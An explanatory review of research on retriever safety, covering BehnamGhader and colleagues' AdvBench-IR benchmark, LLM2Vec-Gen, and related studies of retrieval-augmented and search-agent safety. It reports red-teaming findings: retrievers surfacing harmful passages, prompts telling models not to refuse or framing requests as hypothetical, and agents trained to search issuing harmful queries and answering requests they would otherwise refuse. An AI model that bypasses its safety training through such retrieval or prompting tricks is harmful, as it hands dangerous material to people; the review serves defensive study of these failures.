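# Parishad BehnamGhader's proposals for safer retrievers and retrieval-augmented systems

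## What the authors found and what they recommended

A retriever is a model that ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match a query. Search tools rely on retrievers. Many chatbots do too, through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model receives the highest-ranked passages and answers from them. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, a process called safety alignment, but they have given retrievers much less attention of this kind. Most research on retriever safety has studied outsiders who tamper with the collection, and little has studied users who search an unaltered collection for something dangerous.

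Parishad BehnamGhader is a PhD student at McGill University and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, supervised by Siva Reddy. BehnamGhader works on retrieval-augmented generation and on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that computers use to compare texts. BehnamGhader also helped develop LLM2Vec, a 2024 method for turning a language model into an embedding model.

*Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy, 2025) measures how well six leading retrievers, including LLM2Vec, find harmful passages for people who ask for them. The paper is short and mostly reports these measurements, with a few sentences of recommendations.

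### How a retriever ranks passages

Before any search takes place, the retriever converts every passage in the collection into an embedding. When a query arrives it converts that too, and then orders the passages by how close their embeddings lie to the query's. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the query and the passage, each a list of numbers. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Texts that the model treats as close in meaning score closer to 1, and unrelated texts score lower.

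BehnamGhader and colleagues illustrate this with an invented query for instructions on making a weapon using only certain materials. A passage that meets the condition scores 0.67, a passage with instructions for other materials scores 0.64, and a general description of the weapon scores 0.46. The small gap between the top two is enough to rank the matching passage first. The scoring does not account for whether the request is harmful.

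An ordinary retriever matches a topic, while an instruction-following retriever also accepts detailed conditions on what counts as relevant, such as the one about materials. A doctor could ask for trials of a drug in children and exclude those that the manufacturer funded. Weller, Chang and colleagues (2025) noted in *FollowIR* that virtually no retrieval models let users add such instructions to a query, even though the models were built on language models. Promptriever, one of the six retrievers in the 2025 tests, attempts to fill that gap.

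Malicious retrieval is the deliberate use of a retriever to find harmful information. It differs from corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants false passages that the retriever mistakenly returns when a user asks an innocent question, such as who runs Apple. In malicious retrieval, the user intends harm, nobody has tampered with the collection, and the retriever does what its developers trained it to do. Making the retriever more accurate therefore doesn't solve the problem and may well make it worse.

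### The direct-retrieval experiment

BehnamGhader and colleagues took their harmful queries from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests that other researchers had published in 2023 for testing language models. For each request, the authors had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a language model they describe as unaligned, write an article that complied. The articles averaged about 295 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The authors cut them into 1,796 passages of at most 100 tokens, used the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3-8B to verify that the material was harmful, and mixed it with passages from a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia.

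The harmful queries and their matching passages make up the benchmark AdvBench-IR. Illegal activities account for 36.3% of the queries, cybercrime for 31.7%, misinformation for 13.3%, harassment for 12.5%, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs for 6.2%. (A later paper on safer embeddings, by BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Vec-Gen*, gives 1,796 as the size of the whole collection, Wikipedia included. The 2025 appendix counts only the harmful passages.)

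The measure is top-k accuracy, the share of queries with a correct passage among the first k results. On AdvBench-IR, a lower score means safer retrieval. The authors also tested the retrievers on two ordinary question sets, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, where a higher score is better. DPR and Contriever are the older designs, and the other four retrievers are language models fine-tuned for retrieval.

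| Retriever | Correct harmful passage, top-1 (%) | Correct harmful passage, top-5 (%) | Any harmful passage, top-1 (%) | NaturalQuestions, top-1 (%) | TriviaQA, top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 43.08 | 44.52 | 53.12 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 90.77 | 40.58 | 53.09 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 99.04 | 50.91 | 66.62 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 97.50 | 59.61 | 72.29 |
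| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 99.42 | 50.22 | 66.83 |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 93.85 | 62.66 | 74.65 |

LLM2Vec ranked a correct passage first for 61.35% of the malicious queries, NV-Embed for 59.04% and DPR for 15.96%. Within the first 20 results, LLM2Vec returned a correct passage for 92.88% of the queries and DPR for 56.92%.

These figures understate how much harmful text the retrievers returned. A passage counts as correct only if it comes from the article that the language model wrote for that query. Many AdvBench requests overlap, and 24 of them concern the same kind of weapon, so a retriever can return instructions written for a similar request and be marked wrong. The "any harmful passage" column counts any harmful result, whichever request it was written for. By that measure, five of the six retrievers ranked harmful material first for over 90% of the queries. The difference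 is clearest for Promptriever, which found the correct passage less than half the time but returned harmful text in nearly all of its misses.

On AdvBench-IR, a defence that merely swapped one harmful passage for another would lower top-k accuracy and look like progress. One can conclude that the retriever has become safer only if both columns fall.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models that had been through safety training, but this made little difference. Their average top-1 score on AdvBench-IR is 55.3%, against 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl, which the authors do not list as built on safety-trained models. The authors conclude that alignment transfers poorly to retrieval. A likely reason is that safety training shapes the text a model generates, but a retriever doesn't generate text, and fine-tuning for retrieval rewards it for placing each query close to whatever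 answers it. The comparison is not controlled, since the four retrievers also differ in training data and method. A cleaner test would build the same retriever twice, from an aligned and an unaligned version of one model.

Retrievers that did well on ordinary questions also tended to do well on harmful ones. BehnamGhader and colleagues call the two strongly correlated, which seems to me a slight overstatement for six models.

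The scores in their table give a correlation coefficient of about 0.5 between AdvBench-IR and NaturalQuestions at top-1, and about 0.8 between AdvBench-IR and TriviaQA at top-5. DPR's very low score accounts for much of the correlation. The authors state that all four language-model retrievers beat both older ones on harmful and benign tasks. This is true at top-5, but at top-1 Promptriever scores just below Contriever on the harmful queries.

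BGE-en-icl offers only weak evidence that a retriever could be good at ordinary queries and bad at malicious ones. It has the best scores on both ordinary question sets, yet it finds the correct harmful passage almost nine points less often than LLM2Vec. However, it still ranked some harmful passage first for 93.85% of the malicious queries.

### Fine-grained queries

A second experiment tested whether a malicious user could use detailed conditions to pick out one harmful passage from several similar ones. BehnamGhader and colleagues took 50 varied AdvBench queries and had a language model write ten passages for each. All ten answered the same request but differed in details such as the tools or materials involved. A language model then wrote a detailed query for each passage, meant to single it out. The researchers added the 500 passages to the collection, ran Promptriever, and recorded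 how it ranked each set of ten passages for each of that set's ten detailed queries.

Ranks in this test start at zero, so the matching passage's mean rank of 2.09 means that about two other passages ranked ahead of it on average. When the authors averaged ranks over the 50 requests, the matching passages fell between 1.2 and 3.5 and the alternatives between 5.8 and 17. Promptriever was clearly using the conditions, not just the topic.

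The set-up favored the retriever, though, because the language model wrote each detailed query with the passage in view. Some of the examples in the appendix even follow the passage's steps in order. A real user who has not seen the passage would describe it less well. Other instruction-following retrievers can also be less reliable. In *Can Instructed Retrieval Models Really Support Exploration?*, Maheshwari, Mysore and Zamani (2026) found that the best of them rank relevant results higher than retrievers that ignore instructions, but can be insensitive to instructions or react to them in counter-intuitive ways. The 2.09 is best read as what one capable retriever can do with a very good description.

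### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The main limitation of both experiments is that the harmful passages are synthetic. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that real harmful passages are difficult to collect and that retrievers may be biased towards text written by language models. If so, the scores overstate how easily the same retrievers would find harmful pages written by people.

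Other features of the collection have the same effect. Each harmful article directly answers its query, so it is a closer match than most real documents would be. The other documents come from an encyclopaedia, which has few step-by-step instructions on anything. A web-scale collection would also include news reports, court records and prevention advice on the same subjects, and some of these would rank near the top. Their absence is probably part of the reason the "any harmful passage" scores are nearly perfect.

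The label "harmful" also covers material of widely varying severity. LlamaGuard judged whether the material was harmful, and nobody reports checking whether the instructions would work. McGill NLP's project page shows a sample from the misinformation category that describes a fictional broadcast and ends by sending readers to official public-health sources. Returning that passage does much less damage than returning a working attack on a computer system, but the benchmark counts them equally.

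Even so, the experiment shows that the retrievers return harmful text when it is available. It gives a much less reliable estimate of how often a user of a real search system would find such text.

### The recommendations

BehnamGhader and colleagues end their discussion of fine-grained queries with their central recommendation, that later research produce retrievers "unable to carry out such malicious requests, while maintaining benign retrieval capability". Here "such" refers to detailed requests for specific harmful content, though the rest of the paper gives no reason to exempt simpler ones.

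A retriever needs to be useful as well as safe. One that returned random passages would be safe but useless, and DPR's low score on AdvBench-IR comes with weak results on ordinary questions. The authors' experiment suggests checking for both properties by looking for a low score on AdvBench-IR and high scores on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They do not say what score would count as safe, or how much accuracy on ordinary questions a developer should be willing to give up to reach it.

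A retriever "unable" to find harmful text would also be no use to content moderators and security researchers, who search for such text in order to remove it or defend against it. The paper does not discuss this problem. A separate retriever could serve people with a legitimate need, but the authors do not propose one.

The authors did not test whether retrievers can find sensitive or personally identifiable information, such as private addresses, but they call "investigating and mitigating such capabilities" an important area for future work. In the published version, they also warn that malicious actors could use instruction-following retrievers to search collections of leaked messages for addresses or demographic details, a concern missing from the March 2025 preprint. AdvBench-IR has no category for this, so a good score on it would not show whether a retriever can be misused in this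 way. Such misuse may also be harder to prevent, because the wording of a request may not reveal harm as clearly as it does when someone asks for weapon instructions. A request for someone's address may come from a stalker or from a colleague with a parcel to send.

The authors word their recommendation on test data more mildly, writing that future work "can use more realistic retrieval corpora" to address the limitation about synthetic passages. At least one dataset, HarmURLBench, now partly does this. It pairs real web pages with harmful behaviours from an existing benchmark, according to Hugging Face's *Request access to HarmURLBench*. Its maintainers review access requests by hand and forbid redistribution of the pages, which suggests one reason realistic collections are scarce.

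All of these are calls for future work, addressed to other researchers. The authors tested no defence and gave no scheme for filtering the collection, the incoming queries or the results. They used LlamaGuard only for measurement, never as a filter between a retriever and a user.

No fuller recommendations appear to exist elsewhere. McGill NLP's project page restates the findings without adding proposals. BehnamGhader's website lists no talk or thesis on retriever safety, and the PhD is still in progress. The announcement that accompanied *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* on Hugging Face comes closest to a broader recommendation, with the line "Retrievers need to be aligned too!", but it does not explain how to align them.

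## Building safety into the embedding model

The call to align retrievers did not include a method. BehnamGhader and colleagues posted *LLM2Vec-Gen* in March 2026, revised it in April and published it at the Conference on Language Modeling. In LLM2Vec-Gen, the embedding of a query represents the answer a language model would give. If the model would refuse, the embedding represents a refusal.

This method is one way to build a safety-aligned embedder, an embedding model that keeps harmful queries away from the passages that would satisfy them and still places ordinary queries near the passages that answer them. The method produces general-purpose embeddings, and safety was not its main aim. The paper presents safety and reasoning as among the abilities that these embeddings inherit from the language model.

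### Embedding the answer

A question and the passage that answers it often use different words. Developers usually deal with this by training the model on many matched queries and passages until it places each query close to its passage, but LLM2Vec-Gen needs only the queries for training.

Training starts with 160,000 questions from Tulu, a public dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions. The dataset includes answers, but BehnamGhader and colleagues ignore them and have the language model write its own. A second model, the teacher, turns each new answer into an embedding. The teacher is a version of LLM2Vec built on the same language model and trained without matched pairs. The researchers chose this version because they wanted embeddings that reflect what the answer says, whereas training on pairs teaches a model which passages are relevant to which queries.

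Next, the method appends ten new tokens to each question as placeholders for the answer. The language model processes the question and the ten tokens together, which produces a list of numbers at each of the ten positions. Small trainable layers convert these lists to the right size, and the average of the converted lists is the question's embedding. The language model stays frozen, and training changes only the new tokens and the small layers, which total about 13 million parameters for a model with four billion. Training the largest version, with eight billion parameters, took about three and a half hours on two H100 processors.

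Training tries to minimise the sum of two losses. The alignment loss is the squared distance between e, the teacher's embedding of the answer, and ê, the embedding that the new model predicts from the question alone:

L_align = ‖e − ê‖²

It reaches zero when the model predicts exactly where the teacher would place the answer. The reconstruction loss measures whether the ten positions hold enough information to write the answer out again. Another small layer converts their contents into a prompt, s₁ to s₁₀, which goes back into the frozen language model without the question:

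L_recon = −Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | s₁, …, s₁₀, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Here rⱼ is the j-th token of the answer. The loss is small when the language model, given the ten-part prompt and the answer so far, assigns a high probability to each token that actually comes next.

The alignment loss matters far more for retrieval than the reconstruction loss. In the first version's tests on the four-billion-parameter model, removing the alignment loss cut the average score on ten embedding tasks from 62.4 to 41.8, while removing the reconstruction loss cut it only to 62.1. The reconstruction loss lets people read the embeddings. A language model acting as judge accepted text decoded from the embeddings as a valid continuation of the query in at least 81% of cases, compared with 1% or fewer without the reconstruction loss.

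During a search, the model processes the query and the ten tokens once and returns the embedding, without writing the answer. HyDE, a method from 2023, also searches with answers instead of questions, but it is much slower because it must generate several answers for every query.

### Why a refusal changes the ranking

A safety-trained model refuses to answer some questions, and the teacher embeds those refusals like any other answer. The ten tokens therefore learn to predict a refusal when a query resembles one the model would refuse. When BehnamGhader and colleagues decoded the embedding of a request for a video tutorial on committing fraud, the result was a refusal to give instructions for fraudulent activities, followed by an offer to help with cybersecurity and fraud protection.

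An invented example shows the effect on search. Each embedding has two numbers. The first measures how much a text resembles instructions for a crime, and the second measures how much it resembles an explanation of why the crime is illegal. The collection holds one passage of each kind.

| Embedding of the query (illustrative) | Similarity to harmful passage (1, 0) | Similarity to passage on illegality (0, 1) |
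|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding (0.90, 0.44) | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Refusal embedding (0.50, 0.87) | 0.50 | 0.87 |

All the embeddings have a length of about 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the ordinary embedding and the harmful passage, it is 0.90 × 1 + 0.44 × 0 = 0.90. For the same user query, the ordinary embedding ranks the harmful passage first and the refusal embedding ranks it second.

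Embedding the refusal reverses the ranking only if the collection contains a harmless passage near that embedding. This kind of retriever always returns the nearest passages, however far away they are. If the collection held a passage about gardening instead of the one on illegality, the gardening passage would lie in a third direction and score 0 against either embedding, and the harmful passage would come first again with its 0.50.

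### The measured effect

BehnamGhader and colleagues compared the new method with its teacher on four sizes of Qwen-3, a family of open language models from Alibaba. The harmful queries came from AdvBench-IR. For ordinary queries, the table gives the average over the ten retrieval tasks in the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard test for embedding models.

| Language model | AdvBench-IR top-5, teacher (%) | AdvBench-IR top-5, LLM2Vec-Gen (%) | MTEB retrieval, teacher | MTEB retrieval, LLM2Vec-Gen |
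|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 31.5 | 25.2 | not given | not given |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 46.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 50.8 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 54.2 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 43.3 |

Harmful retrieval fell at every model size. For the 8B model, the number of harmful queries with a correct passage in the top five results fell from 282 to 234 out of 520. The 1.7B model had the largest relative reduction, 22.6%, which the first version of the paper had reported as 43.2%.

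Ordinary retrieval improved for the 1.7B and 8B models and fell by 1.3 points for the 4B model. The authors suggest that embedding an answer can lose the exact words that standard retrieval tests reward. Their decoded examples support this. Given a request for the fight song of a university in Lawrence, Kansas, the 4B version kept the general subject but produced text about the mascot of a different university, the University of Florida.

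LLM2Vec-Gen with the 8B model finds slightly fewer harmful passages than the teacher with the 1.7B model (45.0% against 46.7%), yet scores much higher on ordinary retrieval (43.3 against 34.9). This is the most encouraging comparison because in the 2025 experiments, skill at ordinary and harmful search had mostly risen together.

### How close this comes to the authors' goal

In 2025 BehnamGhader and colleagues asked for retrievers that cannot serve malicious requests. LLM2Vec-Gen still serves many of them. The share of harmful queries that succeed within five results rises with the size of the language model, from 25.2% for the smallest to 45.0% for the largest, the 8B model. The teacher's scores rise in the same way, so the safety gain slows the trend without reversing it, and developers who want better search will generally prefer the larger models.

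The test was also fairly easy, because AdvBench requests state their purpose openly and safety-trained models have little trouble recognising them. The 2025 recommendation concerned detailed requests for specific harmful content, but the 2026 evaluation covers only the plain AdvBench-IR queries. A user who disguised a query's purpose might get an embedding of a helpful answer, which would probably lie closer to the harmful passage than the query itself does.

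In one ablation, BehnamGhader and colleagues trained the 4B embedder on answers from other models in the Qwen-3 family. With answers from Qwen-3-0.6B, the smallest, the embedder generally retrieved more harmful passages than the LLM2Vec baseline, probably because the small model refuses less reliably and the embedder learned to predict compliance. Embedding the answer makes search safer when the model refuses, but may make it more dangerous when the model complies. A frozen, well-aligned language model therefore does not guarantee a safe embedder, and anyone who applies the method also needs to check the training answers.

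The authors themselves raise a different objection. If every harmful query turned into the same refusal, the embeddings would collapse into a single point, and a system that used them could not tell a request for malware from a request for poison. To test this, they decoded the refusals for 100 AdvBench-IR queries, embedded them with a separate model and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The average was 0.377 for the refusals and 0.519 for the queries themselves, so the refusals were more varied. They attribute this to each refusal naming what is being refused.

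They also measured LLM2Vec-Gen's own embeddings of all 520 queries, which matter more because the ranking uses them. The average similarity was 0.668, compared with 0.613 when they instructed the same model to repeat each query instead of answering it. Both figures are well below 1, which rules out a complete collapse, but by this measure the answers are slightly more alike than the queries. Their examples also show signs of blurring. When they looked for text resembling the embedding of a request for data-stealing code, one of the two passages they show was a refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine.

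Blurring could also make the model look safer than it is. A refusal that has lost the details of its request may retrieve a harmful passage written for a different request, so some of the improvement in top-5 accuracy could come from users receiving the wrong harmful passage. *LLM2Vec-Gen* does not report the 2025 paper's "any harmful passage" measure, which would show whether this happens.

Refusals that keep their details also have a drawback, because a refusal to help with fraud is still a text about fraud. The words closest to the embedding of the fraud request included "committing" and "fraudulent" as well as "illegal" and "ethical". If a collection has few harmless passages on the subject, such an embedding may well be closest to the harmful instructions. Keeping the details answers the collapse objection, but it may also be part of why so many harmful queries still succeed.

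Research on image search suggests how much a real collapse would reduce accuracy. Safe-CLIP, a 2024 model that embeds images and captions together, was trained to move each unsafe caption or image towards one fixed safe counterpart. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) note in *SafeR-CLIP* that this lowered its accuracy on general image classification by 22%. Some of the fixed pairs were odd, such as a caption about a gun on a table beside a child matched with one about a cake on a table beside fruit. Yousaf and colleagues instead moved each unsafe item towards the safe item closest to it in meaning, such as a child sitting at a table with food. This improved accuracy by up to 8.0% over earlier methods but did not recover all of the loss. LLM2Vec-Gen gives each query its own refusal and never trains on pairs of safe and unsafe items, which may be why it harms ordinary retrieval so much less.

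### A later result on the same benchmark

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, described in *ULME*, both to embed text and to write answers. The 1.7B, 4B and 8B Qwen-3 versions scored 34.9%, 40.9% and 43.2% on AdvBench-IR, where lower scores are safer. These were 1.3 to 1.8 points lower than LLM2Vec-Gen's scores. Their MTEB retrieval scores of 46.5, 48.1 and 52.3 were much higher than LLM2Vec-Gen's. At first sight, this is the combination called for in the 2025 paper, although the larger models were again less safe.

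None of the three AdvBench-IR scores can be a percentage of 520 queries rounded to one decimal place. For example, 181 successful queries would give 34.8% and 182 would give 35.0%. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but Liu and colleagues state that every number comes from a single run. Because the differences between the scores are so small, it is hard to be confident that ULME is safer at all.

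The cause of any improvement is also unclear. Liu and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that training preserved the language model's safety alignment. Their model has one embedding trained to match queries with relevant documents and another trained to predict the answer, and they used the first for AdvBench-IR. The explanation for LLM2Vec-Gen, that the embedding represents a refusal, therefore does not directly apply.

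Much of the gain in ordinary retrieval probably comes from the training data. ULME was trained on matched queries and documents, which LLM2Vec-Gen does not use. A version of LLM2Vec trained on matched pairs scores even higher on MTEB retrieval, with 49.7, 54.4 and 55.2 at the same three sizes.

### Users who choose another retriever

With the 8B model, the LLM2Vec trained on matched pairs beats LLM2Vec-Gen by almost 12 points on ordinary retrieval. BehnamGhader and colleagues write that where good embedding models trained on such pairs exist, using them directly may be more effective, and they recommend LLM2Vec-Gen mainly where matched data is scarce. They also tried adding matched data to LLM2Vec-Gen, which raised its retrieval score to as much as 52.8 with the 8B model. The paper gives no AdvBench-IR scores for those variants, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain would remain.

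A developer who cares about safety might accept the loss, but a malicious user has no reason to, and no safety-aligned embedder, however good, can stop them from using a different model. LLM2Vec and many other retrievers are free to download, and anyone with a copy of a collection can embed it with whichever model finds the most.

The objection is much weaker when a company hosts the search. The company has already embedded the passages with a model it chose, and a query can only be compared with them if the same model embeds it. Users can't substitute another retriever without first obtaining the passages. Hosted services are therefore where a safety-aligned embedder could do some good.

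Even there, the company would need to control the instruction that accompanies each query. LLM2Vec-Gen embeds an answer because it is instructed to. To embed the queries themselves for their collapse test, the authors told the same model to repeat the query. They don't report how many harmful passages that instruction would retrieve, but a malicious user would have an obvious reason to try it if the service lets users write their own instructions.

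### People with a good reason to search for harmful text

LLM2Vec-Gen would embed a content moderator's search for bomb-making instructions as the same refusal it produces for anyone else who enters the same query, so the moderator could miss some of the passages most in need of removal.

In *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models*, Poppi, Kasarla and colleagues (2025) present HySAC, an image-and-text embedder. They argue that a model should be aware of unsafe content, and that erasing this knowledge makes it worse at telling safe content from unsafe. HySAC places safe items near the centre of its embedding space and unsafe items further out. The operator can move a query inwards, towards safe results, or outwards, towards unsafe ones, before comparing it with the collection.

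A test of this used unsafe captions as queries to search a mixture of safe and unsafe images. Each caption had a matching unsafe image and a safe counterpart. With the queries moved inwards, HySAC ranked the safe counterpart first for 30.5% of queries, compared with 8.0% for Safe-CLIP and 2.0% for CLIP, the widely used model on which both are based. With the queries moved outwards, HySAC ranked the matching unsafe image first for 81.1%, compared with 68.4% for CLIP and 47.7% for Safe-CLIP. HySAC was therefore better than CLIP at both avoiding and finding unsafe images.

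HySAC works on images and captions, and its training needed 165,000 sets of matched safe and unsafe examples. A text retriever would need similar data for subjects such as malware and weapons, where the safe counterpart of a passage is less obvious. The operator would also have to keep control of an adjustable retriever. A search company could give the outward setting only to its moderators, but if it released the model, anyone could use that setting to find harmful material more effectively than before.

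## Why the retriever matters to the safety of the whole system

A person who searches a collection directly reads whatever the retriever returns. In a RAG system, the language model reads the passages first and may refuse to pass on what they contain. If it always refused when it should, the retriever would matter much less. The argument that it does matter has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A safety-trained language model that would refuse a harmful request may answer it when it also receives harmful passages.
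2. The retriever decides which passages the language model receives.
3. Testing the language model on its own therefore does not establish that the whole system is safe.

If this is right, developers must test and control the retriever for the whole system to be safe. The results of BehnamGhader and colleagues support this conclusion. But the argument doesn't show which part developers should repair, because a language model that refused harmful requests whatever passages it received would also keep the answers safe.

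### The 2025 experiment with language models

BehnamGhader and colleagues tested whether passages change the answers by giving several language models the AdvBench requests along with up to ten passages. NV-Embed chose the passages from the same mixture of synthetic harmful articles and Wikipedia as before, and LlamaGuard judged the answers. With ten passages, LlamaGuard flagged 349 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 520 answers (67.12%) as harmful. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct also gave more harmful answers with passages than without. The published version adds GPT-4o-mini to the chart, but its description of the result still refers to "all three" models.

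The prompt made harmful answers more likely by telling the models not to refuse and presenting the request as hypothetical, so the 67.12% reflects these instructions as well as the passages. The tests without passages probably used the same instructions, since the paper prints only one answering prompt. If so, the passages still account for the increase.

The models also received an unusual amount of harmful text, with an average of 8.76 harmful passages out of ten. An AdvBench-IR article yields only about 3.5 passages, so more than half of the harmful ones must have come from articles written for other requests. Few real collections would hold so much harmful text on one subject.

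All four language models date from 2023 or 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. The experiment shows that safety training could fail in this way, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in current models.

### Harmful answers in an ordinary collection

BehnamGhader and colleagues put the harmful passages into the collection themselves, and an ordinary collection might contain none. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) give the best reply to this objection in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They took all their documents from Wikipedia, which also supplied the harmless passages in the 2025 experiments, and had a language model write harmful questions that particular articles answer. This produced 987 questions on subjects such as explosives, cyberattacks and fraud. They tested five open language models on 346 of these questions, spread more evenly over the subjects.

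Each model answered the questions under four conditions. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that it answered correctly.

| Language model | No documents | Documents include the answer | Related documents without the answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
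| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model gave far more correct answers when it had the right article. A safety classifier would not always flag a correct answer, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three classifiers vote on each answer. The classifiers flagged fewer answers than one might expect from the table, but for all five models they flagged the most when the documents contained the answer.

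The models' safety ranking changed as well. By the classifiers' votes, Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer. A developer who chose it over Gemma or Ministral based on ordinary safety tests would have chosen the wrong model for a RAG system. This is fairly direct evidence that testing the language model alone is not enough to judge the safety of the whole system.

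It doesn't fully answer the objection, because the researchers supplied the articles and did not test whether a retriever would find them. The 2025 results on direct retrieval suggest that a good retriever often would. The information is also public and encyclopaedic, so repeating it probably does less damage than the percentages suggest. Still, a company that builds a RAG system on its own files can't assume those files are harmless just because nobody has tampered with them.

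The results with unrelated documents are encouraging for the proposal to make retrievers safer. All five models answered fewer harmful questions correctly with unrelated documents than with none, partly because they replied that the documents lacked the information. A retriever that withholds the relevant passages could therefore make a system safer than its language model alone. This safety is fragile, though, because a model that replies this way has not refused to help.

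### Pages that argue against the harmful act

It is less clear what a safer retriever should return instead. LLM2Vec-Gen's refusal embeddings may lead to passages on why an act is illegal rather than instructions for it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that even seemingly safe pages of this sort can make language models less safe.

The dataset *HarmURLBench* pairs 320 harmful requests with 1,405 relevant, real web pages. The pages were rated from 1 to 5 on topical relevance, which is how closely a page concerns the harmful act, and on stance, which is how far it opposes or enables the act. A police warning about a type of fraud and a guide to committing it could be equally relevant but have opposite stances. The dataset includes 281 pages that strongly oppose the act and 296 that strongly enable it.

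Eight open language models each received a harmful request, fetched a page the researchers had specified, and based an answer on it. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Page the model received | Average harmfulness of the answers (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic | 1.72 |
| Relevant, strongly opposes the act | 2.25 |
| Relevant, mildly opposes it | 2.73 |
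| Relevant, neutral | 2.71 |
| Relevant, mildly enables it | 2.71 |
| Relevant, strongly enables it | 2.91 |

Across all the relevant pages, the average rating was 2.66, and the share of answers rated 3 or higher was 47.1%, up from 28.7% without a page. Off-topic pages had almost no effect, but even pages that strongly opposed the act raised the average by 0.45 points.

Nawal and colleagues think that a relevant page brings out what the model already knows about the subject, whatever the page's stance. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat but wrote a detailed one after receiving a page on evacuation procedures for fire wardens, which contained no bomb threat. When the researchers masked the subject's key words in pages like this, the models refused again.

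By these averages, a retriever that replaced a strongly enabling page with a strongly opposing one would remove about 60% of the increase in harm (0.66 of 1.11 points). This estimate is rough because pages with different stances also differ in length, source and other respects. It suggests that a retriever can prevent much of the added harm by returning warnings instead of instructions, and more of it by returning nothing relevant.

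These findings seem to conflict with those of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, who found that related documents without the answer mostly did not raise the rate of harmful answers. The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Both studies tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Qwen became more harmful both with related documents that lacked the answer and with pages that strongly opposed the act, but Gemma did not with either. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested are versions of Qwen-2.5, and strongly opposing pages raised their average by about 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. But the choice of models can't explain the whole difference, because mildly opposing and neutral pages did make Gemma more harmful.

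The main experiment tested how language models use passages, not how retrievers select them, because no retriever chose the pages. In a further test, Nawal and colleagues split the pages into short passages and used a keyword-based retriever to pick those closest to the harmful request. The answers were still 0.88 points more harmful than without a page. Ranking by relevance gave no protection, as one would expect if relevance causes the problem.

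How a system combines searching with answering matters too. The average fell from 2.66 to 2.44 when the models fetched the page in response to a harmless message and received the harmful request only afterwards. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has already acted on it by fetching a page. A developer could therefore test the retriever and the language model separately, find both acceptable, and still miss a danger in how they work together.

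### Language models that write their own queries

In a search agent, the language model writes queries, reads the results and searches again until it can answer, so the results it reads depend on its own queries as well as on the retriever.

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same language models without search. After further training that rewarded only correct answers to ordinary questions, the rate rose to as much as three times that of the original models. They describe how this can happen without bad intent. For example, an agent asked about kidnapping may look up court cases to explain the legal consequences, then repeat the operational details it finds in them.

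Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that the queries themselves can also become less safe. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train Qwen and Llama models to answer factual questions by searching. In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before. The trained Qwen scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusal, compared with 91.8 for the version without search training. The trained version often turned a harmful request into a harmless search, for example on the legal consequences of money laundering.

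When a short prompt led the models to search before they could refuse, refusal scores fell by up to 23.8%, and safety scores fell by up to 31.8% for answers and 69.6% for search queries. The trained models often made several harmful searches in a row. Yang and colleagues found similar results with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and with live Google searches, so the effect does not depend on a collection that researchers have filled with harmful text.

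Models trained to search tend to repeat the question closely, probably because their training rewards correct answers and close repetition helps find them. This habit also makes harmful queries more explicit. An ordinary retriever would find relevant material for such queries, but a safety-aligned embedder might be relatively good at blocking them, since BehnamGhader and colleagues tested LLM2Vec-Gen on plainly worded harmful requests. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhan and colleagues tried a safety-aligned retriever, so it is unclear how much one would help.

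### Whether a better language model would be enough

A developer might reply that the language model is the real problem, and that a better-trained one would refuse harmful requests whatever passages it received. There is good evidence that training helps a great deal. Zhan and colleagues trained agents on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests, rewarding safe and helpful answers and penalising unsafe search queries. This cut a seven-billion-parameter model's harmful answers by over 90% on three test sets, while its accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained only for accuracy.

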